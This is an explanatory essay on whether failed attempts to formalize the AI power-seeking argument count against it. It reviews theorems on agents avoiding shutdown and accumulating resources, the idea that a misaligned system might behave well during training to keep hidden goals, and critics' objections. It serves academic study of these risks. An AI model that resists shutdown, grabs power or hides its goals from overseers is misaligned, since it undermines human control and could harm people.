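# Whether repeated failure to formalize an AI risk argument is evidence against it

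## What it means to formalize an argument, and what counts as failing

Several well-known arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger humanity were first made in ordinary language. Computer scientists and philosophers have since tried to turn some of them into theorems. Most of these theorems depend on assumptions that real AI systems do not satisfy, and people who follow the subject disagree about whether this is evidence against the arguments.

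The argument at the centre of the dispute is that a capable AI system will tend to seek power, whatever its goal. More money, computing capacity or influence makes many different goals easier to reach, and a system that someone has switched off can reach almost none of them.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals against modification. The paper calls these tendencies "drives", meaning only that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro 2016) simplifies the point to an example about a chess robot. A robot that is off plays no chess, so a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on. Omohundro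 reported that a nine-year-old nephew easily followed the logic. Although the argument is simple enough for a child to follow, it has not quickly led to a theorem.

Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) separates final goals, which an agent values for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it values for what they lead to. He argues that certain instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Each has exceptions. For instance, an agent might alter its final goals so that others can trust its promises, and an agent without efficient technology may use up more resources than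 it gains by trying to gather them.

Neither author made much use of the word "power". It became the umbrella term later, and it carries most of the weight in a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who set out a complete argument from power-seeking to catastrophe. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives six premises, all about the period up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, that understand what power over people would let them do, and that beat the best humans at tasks which confer power, such as science or strategy.
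2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with very large effects (more than $1 trillion of damage, say).
5. Some of this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
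6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Each premise assumes the ones before it. Carlsmith put the probability of the whole chain at about 5% in April 2021 and at more than 10% a year later. Premises 3 and 4 rely on instrumental convergence. If power helps with nearly every goal, then a system with slightly wrong goals has a reason to seek it, and goals that give no such reason are hard to find. Carlsmith concedes that the report uses concepts that would benefit from more precision, and warns readers that the imprecision might mislead them.

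### Definitions, hypotheses, proof

Formalizing an argument means restating it with exact definitions and assumptions, then proving its conclusion, or something close to it, from these alone. The definitions fix what each term refers to, and the assumptions are the conditions that must hold for the result to apply.

One of Bostrom's examples, the usefulness of information, already has a tidy formal treatment. Define the value of a piece of information as the expected payoff of the best decision made with it, minus the expected payoff of the best decision made without it. ("Expected" means averaged over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.) Assume that the agent always picks the action with the highest expected payoff, that the information is free, that the agent does not care about knowing or not knowing for its own sake, and that nobody else can see what it knows. Then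 the value of information is never negative. Writing U(a) for the payoff of action a, and S for what the agent learns:

E[ maxₐ E[U(a) | S] ] ≥ maxₐ E[U(a)]

The left side is the agent's expected payoff if it looks before choosing, and the right side is its expected payoff if it chooses blind. An informed agent can always ignore what it learned and act as it would have anyway, so looking cannot make its best plan worse. Suppose a prize worth 1 is equally likely to be in either of two boxes. Choosing blind has an expected payoff of 0.5 and looking inside first raises it to 1, so the look is worth 0.5. A weather report is worth 0 because it has no bearing on which box holds the prize.

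All of that follows from the hypotheses, but actual agents may not satisfy them, and Bostrom remarks that such idealizations often fail in the real world. Some people prefer not to know certain things. Knowledge can also hurt an agent when others can see what the agent knows. For example, a witness whom everyone knows to be ignorant of a secret is safer than one who has learned it.

So anyone who applies a theorem to a real system must also claim that the theorem fits, meaning that the system meets its hypotheses at least approximately, which the proof does not establish. People support claims of fit with observation, experiment and judgment, and can reasonably disagree about them long after everyone has accepted the proof. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) acknowledged this in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, an early attempt to formalize Omohundro's argument. They wrote that their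 models bear out the intuitions of Omohundro and Bostrom "at least insofar as these simple models apply to reality".

There is no general rule for how closely a formal model must fit the situation it represents. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that the theorem about free information is instructive even though information is almost never free, and that economists learn from models of infinitely repeated games even though no real game goes on forever. That seems right, but small departures from a model's assumptions are harmless only if the conclusion still holds under them, which needs its own support.

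### Four ways to fall short

An attempt to formalize an argument can fail in any of these ways:

- Nobody finds a theorem. Tarsney, reviewing the literature in 2025 before offering some new definitions, judged that no satisfactory general formalization of the claim about power yet existed.
- The theorem does not fit real systems. Alexander Turner and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), prove results about perfectly optimal behaviour under randomly chosen rewards, while developers train imperfect systems on rewards they have picked.
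- Researchers prove a weaker or different conclusion. A proof that agents tend to keep their options open is not a proof that they would take control of the world to do so.
- The theorem is true by definition. If "power" simply means the ability to get what one wants, then power helps one get what one wants, and nothing about AI follows.

In ordinary prose, it is easy to confuse a claim with a weaker one. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) notes that Bostrom's thesis contains two claims, that certain things would help with many goals and that many agents will pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank for it, even if sure of getting away with it, because other things matter too. Carlsmith's argument needs a third and much stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power to a degree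 that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. A theorem might prove the first claim without proving the third.

It is harder than it looks to tell whether a claim is merely true by definition. Carlsmith writes that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition", and the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whom Tarsney quotes, objects that some definitions of power make its usefulness a tautology and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney replies that a result can be easy to prove and still be informative. If having more power means being able to reach more possible outcomes, whatever the agent wants, it still takes a short argument to show that agents with randomly chosen goals tend to seek power. The result also implies that some of them would take a risk to get it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares likewise expected their theorems to seem trivial to anyone who already found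 Omohundro's reasoning obvious.

A researcher who lacks a proof can nearly always get one by making stronger assumptions, proving a weaker claim, or defining terms so that the conclusion follows automatically. The number of published theorems is therefore a poor measure of progress. A better measure is how much of the original claim can be proved from assumptions that hold for real systems.

### What a failure could count against

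A failed attempt to formalize an argument might count against a concept in the argument, the argument as a whole, or its conclusion. It can count against one of these without counting against the others.

AI risk arguments rely on the idea that future systems will be "goal-directed", but the researcher Katja Grace doubts that the term keeps one meaning throughout. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists the usual reasons to expect such systems: companies will find them valuable, training may produce them unintentionally, and, according to the coherence argument, capable agents will act as if maximizing expected utility (a numerical score for how much they value each outcome) because others can exploit agents that do not. A thoroughgoing utility maximizer might well want control of everything. But Grace also imagines a machine built from a huge number of if-then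 rules that reliably tidies a house and never looks for a new way of doing it. Customers might be content with that. If commercial pressure favours the tidying machine and only the maximizer is dangerous, then each premise is true on some reading of "goal-directed", but no single reading makes them all true.

A concept is confused in the strict sense if it runs several different things together, so that no single definition makes all the premises using it true. Grace leaves open whether goal-directedness is confused in this way. She says it is unclear whether the different uses of the term coincide, and she allows that someone may be able to fill the gap.

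A sound argument has true premises and a conclusion that follows from them, so an argument that depends on a confused concept is unsound as it stands. Clear concepts do not guarantee soundness, since a precise premise can still be false. An unsound argument can also have a true conclusion. For example, a government could build an AI system to gain power, lose control of it, and bring about the outcome Carlsmith describes. No theorem about what most possible goals have in common would bear on that case.

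### Explication

Mostly in the 1940s, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap worked out how to replace a vague concept with an exact one that serves the same purposes, which he called explication. His 1950 book on probability, quoted in Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, sets four requirements for the new concept: similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. The new concept is similar enough if it can replace the old one in most of its uses, though Carnap allowed considerable differences. A concept is fruitful if it lets people state many general laws or theorems. Zoologists, for example, replaced the everyday concept of fish, which included whales, with a narrower one about which they could say far more.

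Carnap's work on confirmation shows that a confused concept can be clarified instead of abandoned. Scientists say that evidence "confirms" a hypothesis, but Carl Hempel found that a few seemingly obvious principles about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on Carnap explains, the word covers two relations. Evidence may leave a hypothesis probable, above some threshold, or it may make the hypothesis more probable than it was. If the threshold is 80% and a finding lowers a hypothesis's probability from 95% to 90%, the finding confirms the hypothesis in the first sense but counts against it in the second. Some of Hempel's principles hold for one relation and some for the other, so once Carnap defined the two separately, the absurd result no longer followed.

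Peter Strawson complained that explication, which replaces an everyday concept with an exact one, changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Dutilh Novaes and Reck find a related tension within Carnap's own list. People learn something new from a formal concept only if it departs from the informal one somewhere, and critics can then say that it concerns something else.

Both complaints apply to the literature on power-seeking. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. Their definition is exact, and fruitful enough to support several theorems. Thorstad answers that an agent could seek power in that sense out of a selfless desire to benefit humanity, so the definition leaves out what made power alarming. Thorstad adds that few versions of the argument include much discussion of what "power" means. Carnap wanted that discussion to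 come before the definition, with examples of what the term should and should not cover. Without it, readers have little basis for judging how similar the definition is to the original concept.

Some people count repeated failures to formalize the power-seeking argument as evidence against it. They suspect that terms such as "power" and "goal-directed" change meaning between its premises, and that attempts to define them exactly keep exposing the change. They think each further failure makes it less likely that a repaired version of the argument exists.

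Their opponents hold that decades can pass before a sound insight gets its first adequate theorem or model, a delay called formalization lag here. They think the failures reflect the state of the mathematics and provide little evidence about how AI systems will behave.

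## The attempts to prove that AI systems will seek power

Six attempts to formalize the power-seeking argument appeared between 2015 and 2025. Each describes an agent mathematically, assumes little about what it wants, and tries to prove that it will probably behave in a certain way, such as taking resources or avoiding shutdown. The later attempts mostly drop assumptions that the earlier ones needed. A framework published in December 2026 models the training of AI systems directly, but it is not about power.

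### Stripping a region for resources

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares made the earliest attempt, which *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) describes in detail. Their model divides the universe into regions, and a very capable agent assigns a utility to every state a region could be in. The agent tries to maximize the sum of these utilities over all regions and a fixed number of time steps. At each step it decides what to do in every region and how many resources to spend there. Some actions yield new resources, which it can then spend in any region.

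A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region that always returns the resources the agent put in and sometimes returns more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved three theorems about agents that can get one:

- If the agent does not care what happens in a region, taking a cheap lunch there never makes its best plan worse.
- If the extra resources would let it do better elsewhere, every optimal plan extracts resources from the region it does not care about.
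- If it does care about the region, every optimal plan still extracts resources there, provided the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose in that region.

They illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits. The agent can burn a 1, which scrambles the bit and yields a unit of energy, or use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It values each 1 by the weight it gives that region, and tries to maximize the total. Suppose humans live in a region with weight 1, and another region has weight 3. Burning a 1 in the humans' region loses the agent 1 unit of value per time step, but the energy lets it create a 1 in the other region worth 3 per time step. The agent will keep burning 1s in the humans' region as long as the other region has 0s to flip.

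With the weights swapped, the agent burns bits elsewhere to improve the region where the humans live. The theorems hold in both cases, so the outcome for the humans depends on the weights, and Thorstad objects that Benson-Tilsen and Soares give no reason to expect a low weight for humans. They partly anticipate this objection. The agent interferes with the humans' region whatever the weight, and human preferences are complicated enough that an agent pushing the region to an extreme would probably not satisfy them. That may be right, but it does not follow from the theorems. The model also fits real systems poorly, because it requires an agent that perfectly maximizes a known utility function, and that function must split neatly by region.

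### Decision processes and power

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* aims for a result that does not depend on any particular goal. Turner and colleagues work with Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a system tries actions and training makes the well-rewarded ones more common. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, and, for each state and action, the probability of moving to each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

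A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The agent collects the reward of each state it visits, and a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards, so a reward of 1 that arrives after k steps counts as γᵏ. An agent with γ close to 1 is patient. A policy is optimal for a reward function if no other policy has a higher expected total discounted reward.

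Let R be a reward function, and let V*(s) be the highest expected total that an agent starting from state s can achieve under R. Turner and colleagues turn the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals into a number for each state by averaging over many reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

They subtract R(s) because the agent does not control its starting state. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step, so that the result stays bounded as γ approaches 1.

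For example, a very patient agent can either shut down or enter a room. Shutdown is a single state that it can never leave. The room leads to three other end states, and the agent can pick one and stay there forever. Each end state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Because the agent is very patient, its choice depends almost entirely on the reward of the state where it ends up. It therefore shuts down only if shutdown has the highest of the four rewards, which by symmetry happens 1 time in 4. The room also has more power under this definition, because the best of three draws averages 3/4 and a single draw averages 1/2.

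### What "most reward functions" means

The figure of 1 in 4 depends on how the example draws the rewards. Turner and colleagues wanted to avoid choosing a distribution, so their theorems count rearrangements instead. Suppose the four end states have rewards of 10, 5, 2 and 0. Shutdown gets the 10 in 6 of the 24 ways to assign these rewards to the states, and entering the room is optimal in the other 18. "Most reward functions favour the room" means that, for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the room as favour shutdown.

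This count gives every rearrangement the same weight, though according to a footnote in the paper, some may be more likely than others in practice. If developers put the 10 on shutdown because they want the system to shut down, shutting down is optimal regardless of the 18 other arrangements.

The proof also requires that swapping the labels of some states turn everything the agent could do after one action into something it could do after the other. In the example, swapping shutdown with one of the room's end states does this. Without such a swap, an action that offers more options can still be the worse choice in most cases. Suppose one action leads to outcome X for certain, while another offers a choice between two gambles, one with a 70% chance of Y and a 30% chance of Z, and the other with the reverse. If two of the outcomes are worth 10 and the third is worth 0, there are three possible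 arrangements. X is the better choice in the two where it is worth 10, because the best gamble is then worth only 7.

### A tautology and its replacement

The first version of the theory relied on a different theorem, and its interpretation did not hold up. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a December 2019 post, Turner credited Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy with finding the problem. Under the theorem, if one set of possible paths contributes 2K times as much to a state's power as another, it is at least K times as likely to contain the best path. This apparent link between power and behaviour is partly built in, because the definition of a set's contribution already includes its likelihood of containing the best path. Nobody can work out the contribution without knowing the likelihood first. Turner called the relationship "a bit tautological" and toned down the claims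 about what the proofs meant, though he knew of no errors in them.

An example in the same post rules out the simpler theorem that an agent will always head for the most powerful state it can reach. A student can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school for a third. College remains open after trade school, so trade school leaves all three careers within reach and gives the student more power. But if each career is equally likely to be the best one, going straight to college is the right choice two times out of three, because trade school would only delay the student. Turner still thought there was a good chance of proving that agents tend to move towards states with more control over the future, given where they start.

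The version published in 2021 has the theorems about rearrangements. One covers agents with any discount rate, but it requires a very exact match between the two sets of options. For perfectly patient agents, which care only about average reward in the long run, the match has to hold only for the places where the agent might eventually settle. Such agents tend not to settle in any given state if they could settle in others. The same result implies that a robot will tend not to stay forever in the middle of a particular room. Shutdown is different because it has no exit, so an agent that will settle somewhere else has to avoid it altogether, whereas it can pass through the middle of the room.

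Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man. In one position, a ghost kills the player immediately if they go left, while the other directions leave thousands of possible endings. Under most reward functions, not just the game's own scoring, a patient player does best by not going left.

Besides perfect optimality, these results assume a finite number of states and an agent that can see which state it is in. Turner and colleagues note that most real tasks violate the second assumption, and that irregular randomness can break the match between sets of options. If one of the ghosts moved at random, for instance, no policy could guarantee a particular final screen, and the match with the single certain ending on the left would disappear. They expect the main conclusions to generalize anyway. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that patient agents will tend to accumulate resources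 at the expense of others, and they say they do not yet understand when power-seeking leads an agent to disempower anyone else.

### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption that decisions are optimal. They treat decision-making as a function that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and returns a probability for each outcome. The function could represent a perfect planner, a careless one, or a whole training process that produces a policy. It is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if every setting that favours A can be rearranged into one that favours B. If n different rearrangements each do this, and no two ever produce the same setting, then at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

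Suppose a game of Pac-Man can end in three ways, with the player killed by the ghost, reaching a cherry or reaching an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these endings in six ways, two of which give death the 10. In either of these, swapping death's value with the cherry's or the apple's produces an arrangement in which the player prefers to survive. The swaps produce all four remaining arrangements, so the arrangements that favor survival outnumber those that favor death by 2 to 1. The 2021 theorem guaranteed only that at least as many arrangements would favor survival as death. In the earlier example of the room with three end states, the new theorem gives the full ratio of 3 to 1.

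Even an agent that ignores its rewards and picks one of the three endings at random counts as retargetable. It will usually survive, because two of the three endings involve survival, so the tendency in the paper's title extends to agents with no goals. An agent that always heads for the ghost, whatever the setting, does not count as retargetable.

Turner and Tadepalli also apply the idea to learning algorithms, using *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects items. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores so poorly that it never learns to leave the first room. No choice of rewards can make it leave, so it is not retargetable in this sense. A better algorithm could also explore three neighbouring rooms, with a reward that depends on which items the player holds at the end. A player who stays in the first room can get a key,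 and one who leaves can get a sword as well. If training produces a player who stays, the key must be worth more than the sword. Swapping their values then produces a player who leaves to get the sword.

The paper speculates that better algorithms are generally more retargetable, since developers want algorithms they can point at many different tasks. If so, progress in AI would bring real systems closer to satisfying the theorem's hypotheses, which would be unusual for an idealized model.

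The result still depends on counting all settings equally. To apply it to future AI systems, Turner and Tadepalli also assume that different rewards would give a system different goals, which they label as speculation. A footnote cites Turner's argument that reward modifies a network during training but does not necessarily become the network's goal. They also list cases where the results do not apply or should not cause concern, including systems that share human interests and systems that are retargetable only in their immediate actions, not in their final outcomes.

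### Goals that fit the training data

A developer who has trained a system knows something about its goals, because it behaved acceptably during training. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) adds this information to the theory. During training, an agent visits only some of the possible states. Many reward functions assign the same rewards to those states but different rewards to the rest. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent ends up with a goal matching one of these functions, then place it in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on.

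Their proof swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can keep returning to. The swap leaves the rewards in the training data unchanged, so the data cannot rule out the swapped goal. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, shutdown gives a reward of 20 once, and the other state gives a reward of 1 at every step. Staying in that state forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the agent shuts down. After the swap, staying is worth 200 and shutdown is worth 1, so the agent carries on. Every goal of this kind that favours shutdown has a partner that fits the data equally well and favours carrying on. But the swap does not always turn a goal that favours carrying on into one that favours shutdown. If both states give a reward of 1, the agent already prefers to carry on, and swapping the rewards changes nothing.

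This is an improvement because the count no longer includes goals that the training data contradict, but it still treats all the remaining goals alike. Two goals can fit the same data while one is far easier for a network to learn, and the theorem does not identify the easier one. The proof also requires that the new shutdown state be absent from the training data. If developers train a system to accept shutdown, a defender of the theorem would have to argue that shutdown in the new situation counts as a different state.

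### Agents with random goals

Philosophers have also asked what we can predict about an agent when we know almost nothing about its goals. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, as Thorstad summarizes it, finds only that such an agent would tend to preserve its options, preserve its current goals, and leave less of the future to chance. It does not find that the agent would tend to seek power in any worrying sense. Gallow argues that disempowering humanity might even reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer other agents to interact with. And an agent that prefers to keep its options open need not do everything it can to protect them.

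Tarsney reached a more favourable conclusion using decision trees instead of Markov decision processes. At some points in a tree the agent chooses, at others the next step is random, and each path ends in an outcome. The agent maximizes expected utility, and its utilities are random, subject to three conditions. No outcome is favoured in advance, no pattern of utilities is ruled out, and the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. This setup avoids the earlier reward theorems' assumption that a goal is a sum of rewards collected over time.

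In Tarsney's framework, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. He makes "wider range" precise in four ways:

- Under inclusion, the more powerful position offers every lottery that the other one does, and some others besides. An agent with random goals is then more likely to choose it than the alternative.
- Under interiority, the more powerful position extends the range in every direction, as extra money might if it helped with absolutely any goal. The agent then chooses it with probability 1.
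- Permuted inclusion requires only that the first condition holds after some relabelling of the outcomes. The agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position, but may be no more likely.
- Permuted interiority relaxes the second condition in the same way. The agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position, but not certain to.

Inclusion and interiority rarely hold exactly, because most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others. Tarsney therefore asks whether a better definition could rank every pair of positions and still predict what an agent with random goals would choose, and he proves that none can. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other three at 1/3 each. In another, it can raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.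 An agent that likes every outcome except one does better in the first position, where its chance of avoiding the bad outcome is 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that likes only one outcome does better in the second, where its chance of getting that outcome is 1/2 rather than 1/3. Which position a random agent probably prefers depends on how common these two types are, and the conditions on its utilities don't determine that.

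The difficulty mostly goes away for an agent that has a chance at absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for an expected utility maximizer. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, unless the agent's prospects are already very good without it or seeking it would greatly set back its goals. The power-seeking argument is therefore more informative about a superhuman system that could plausibly take control of the world than about one that has to compete with many rivals of similar strength.

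Tarsney acknowledges other gaps. He does not claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, and he doubts the usual arguments that capable agents must maximize expected utility. One agent's power, as he defines it, also does not always come at another's expense. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept anyone else's suggestion, each has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not defer to one another, and Tarsney leaves the formal study of such cases to others.

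### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad raises three objections to the theorems of Turner and colleagues, and two of them also apply to some of the later work. One is about whether the threat is durable, meaning hard to fix. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. The agent can do only harmless things there, such as counting sheep.

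If shutdown in the room example is replaced with Dreamland, which has 12 harmless end states, there are 15 end states with independent rewards from the same distribution. The best of them has a 12 in 15 chance of being in Dreamland. The reasoning that made shutdown unlikely therefore implies that the agent will probably go to Dreamland. Tarsney's permuted inclusion also favours Dreamland, since relabelling can turn the room's three outcomes into three of Dreamland's twelve.

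Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two bad choices. If they accept the conclusion, developers can deal with the threat by building a Dreamland. They could instead reject it on the grounds that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between ways of counting sheep, but they could then no longer rely on counting states. If the agent values all 12 Dreamland states equally, they behave like a single state, and Dreamland is best in only 1 case out of 4. The result therefore depends on how many outcomes the agent values differently, which the theorems take as given.

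Defenders can reply that many goals would depend on how the world outside Dreamland differs from state to state. An agent that wants to cure a disease or make money gets nothing from a more elaborate Dreamland. I think this reply is right in substance, but it assumes something about which goals real systems are likely to have, and the theorems were supposed to hold without that assumption.

Thorstad's charge of premise shifting is that the theorems support a different claim from the one the argument needs. A tendency to avoid shutdown helps explain why people could not simply switch off a system that was already trying to disempower humanity, but not why the system would try in the first place. Defenders can fairly answer that Turner and colleagues never claimed to explain this. Their paper states that the results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power, and it presents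 the accumulation of resources as a conjecture. Tarsney's result about absolute power helps explain why a system would try, but only for agents that have a good chance of getting such power and little to lose by trying.

The remaining objection is that an actual agent acts on the values it has, so rearranging them reveals little about how it will behave. The count would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of the rearrangements, and Thorstad doubts that it could. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers describes a possible person, but not one he nearly became. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options greatly increases the share of rearrangements that favour a crime, but does not make him more likely to commit one. A capable system that learns from reasonably good training data might be similar.

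Krakovna and Kramar partly answer this by counting only goals that fit the training data. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a further reason for concern, without a theorem. A system with the wrong goals might behave well throughout training because it expects its supervisors to penalize bad behaviour, and so earn high rewards that reinforce the goals it already has. Training would then fail to remove those goals, and the system's good behaviour would not reveal them. Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent system would be enough to worry about. These answers are reasonable, but they shift the dispute to what training does, which counting rearrangements cannot settle.

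### A model of training itself

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) addresses that question with a mathematical framework for why traits spread during reinforcement learning. A trait can be any tendency in a model's behaviour. A closely related paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), applies the Price equation, which biologists use to relate the spread of a trait to its correlation with reproductive success. In training, reward replaces reproductive success.

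In the simplest case, training makes each behaviour more common in proportion to its reward. Suppose half of a model's responses show some trait, and these earn 0.6 on average while the others earn 0.4. The average reward is 0.5, so after one round the share of responses with the trait rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.5, or 0.6. This happens even if the trait doesn't cause the higher reward, as long as it occurs more often in the responses that earn it.

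*Trait Hitchhiking* demonstrates this with a small artificial policy, a table of probabilities for a finite set of actions. Reward depended only on a hidden measure of each action's quality, not on the trait. The trait became more common when it correlated with high quality and rarer when it correlated with poor quality, as the equation predicts. A trait that none of the available actions displayed could not spread, however useful it might have been.

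The framework of van der Weij and colleagues predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake. The idea partly resembles instrumental convergence, in which strategies also gain from being useful for many purposes. But it concerns the environments in which developers actually train their systems, so researchers can measure how a trait correlates with reward instead of assuming that every conceivable goal counts equally. The framework does not show that varied training favours seeking power. A model that seeks reward might take control of the process that awards it, or it might simply do what its graders like.

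### How the hypotheses changed

Turner and colleagues removed the assumption of a particular utility function, and Turner and Tadepalli removed the assumption of optimal behaviour. Krakovna and Kramar excluded goals that contradict the training data. Tarsney removed the restriction to rewards that add up over time, but his agents are again perfect maximizers. None of the six attempts derives from real training how likely each possible goal is, so none can infer that a particular system will probably seek power from the claim that most goals favour seeking it. There is also still no general proof that an agent that keeps its options open will disempower humanity.

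| Attempt | Agent and setting | Result | Where it misses real systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | Perfect maximizer with a utility for each region | Takes resources from a region if the gain elsewhere is large enough | The outcome for humans depends on weights that the model does not explain |
| Turner and colleagues | Optimal policies in finite, fully visible decision processes | Most rearrangements of rewards favour keeping options open and avoiding shutdown | Learned policies are rarely optimal, and developers do not choose rewards at random |
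| Turner and Tadepalli | Any decision-maker that new settings can redirect | At least n times as many settings favour the larger set of outcomes | All settings count equally, and the link from rewards to goals is speculative |
| Krakovna and Kramar | Trained agent with a goal that fits its training data | Likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation | All goals that fit the data count equally |
| Gallow | Agent with almost unknown desires | Tends to preserve options and goals and to leave less to chance | Supports no worrying form of power-seeking without further assumptions |
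| Tarsney | Maximizer of expected utility with random utilities | Tends to choose more power, but no useful measure of power ranks every pair of positions | Real goals may be far from random |
| Van der Weij and colleagues | Models undergoing reinforcement learning | Varied training favours strategies that work in many environments | Concerns traits such as seeking reward, and proves nothing about power |

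## The case that repeated failure counts against the argument

In May 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen complained on the podcast EconTalk that people who fear human extinction from AI had never produced a model of how it would happen. He had asked many well-informed people for one. In about 20 years of serious discussion, he said, "there isn't a single model done. Period. Flat out." *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, a forum post, excerpts the interview, including his comparison with COVID and climate change, fields in which scientists publish models that anyone can inspect and then test them against data. Cowen wanted people who worry about extinction to show their models and assumptions so that others could discuss them, and he did not want anyone to dismiss the idea.

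Cowen's *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* reprints the show's summary of his position, which is that people worried about AI need a more convincing case and are too willing to expand state power to reduce an uncertain risk. Some philosophers go beyond saying that the case lacks support. They think the arguments themselves are faulty because some words change meaning from one premise to the next.

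### Models, theorems and data

Cowen asked for a model that can be tested against data, whereas the power-seeking theorems establish what follows from their assumptions and can be proved without data. A simple epidemic model, for example, divides people into susceptible, infected and recovered. If each infected person would infect R others in a fully susceptible population, and only a share s is still susceptible, each infects about R × s. Researchers estimate R from early case counts, predict the later counts, and check the predictions against the actual counts.

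Turner and colleagues had published theorems with explicit assumptions years before the interview, so Cowen overstated his complaint if he meant mathematical work of any kind. The complaint was fair if he meant models like the ones for COVID, because nobody had fitted the theorems to data, and they do not describe how a system would get from avoiding shutdown to ending the world.

Commenters on the forum post suggested some candidates. One proposed Carlsmith's six-premise argument but doubted that Cowen would like it. The probabilities Carlsmith multiplies come from his own judgement, not from measurements. Another commenter had built a small simulation in which alignment improves at first, then collapses once the AI's skill at deception exceeds people's capacity to oversee it. The commenter sent it to Cowen and reported that the two of them agreed it was interesting but not evidence.

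Larger models have the same limitation. The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR), which published its main report in 2022, maps the hypotheses and disagreements in the debate as a network. Its software can combine probabilities for them, but users have to supply those probabilities. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) compares scenarios of extinction and abundance by their effect on human welfare, and finds that even a small chance of extinction would justify heavy spending on safety. That chance is one of the model's inputs, so a sceptic cannot use the model to find out whether it is 10% or one in a billion.

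One of Cowen's critics doubted that the kind of model Cowen wanted could exist even for a real danger. The critic's example was a forecaster 10 million years ago trying to show that the descendants of chimpanzees might one day threaten the descendants of ground sloths. The animals lived on different continents, a sloth could crush a chimpanzee in a fight, and there was no trend to extrapolate, so the forecaster would have had to tell speculative stories about apes inventing weapons. The example is a good reason not to treat the lack of a fitted model as strong evidence of safety, but it gives little reason to believe any particular story, because the critic picked it knowing how it turned out.

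Some parts of the AI risk argument are easier to model than the whole. Many versions involve an AI system that improves itself, and how far it gets depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. In a factory-building game, each mining machine yields material for more machines, so their number grows exponentially until they cover all the ore. A compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run, can produce a faster version of itself, but the gains soon stop. Suppose the first improvement adds 10 points of ability and each later one is k times the size of the one before. The total gain never exceeds 10 / (1 − 0.5) = 20 points if k is 0.5, but it has no limit if k is 1 or more. Researchers can look for evidence about k, and both sceptics and people worried about AI risk could accept the result.

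### Uncertainty and the burden of proof

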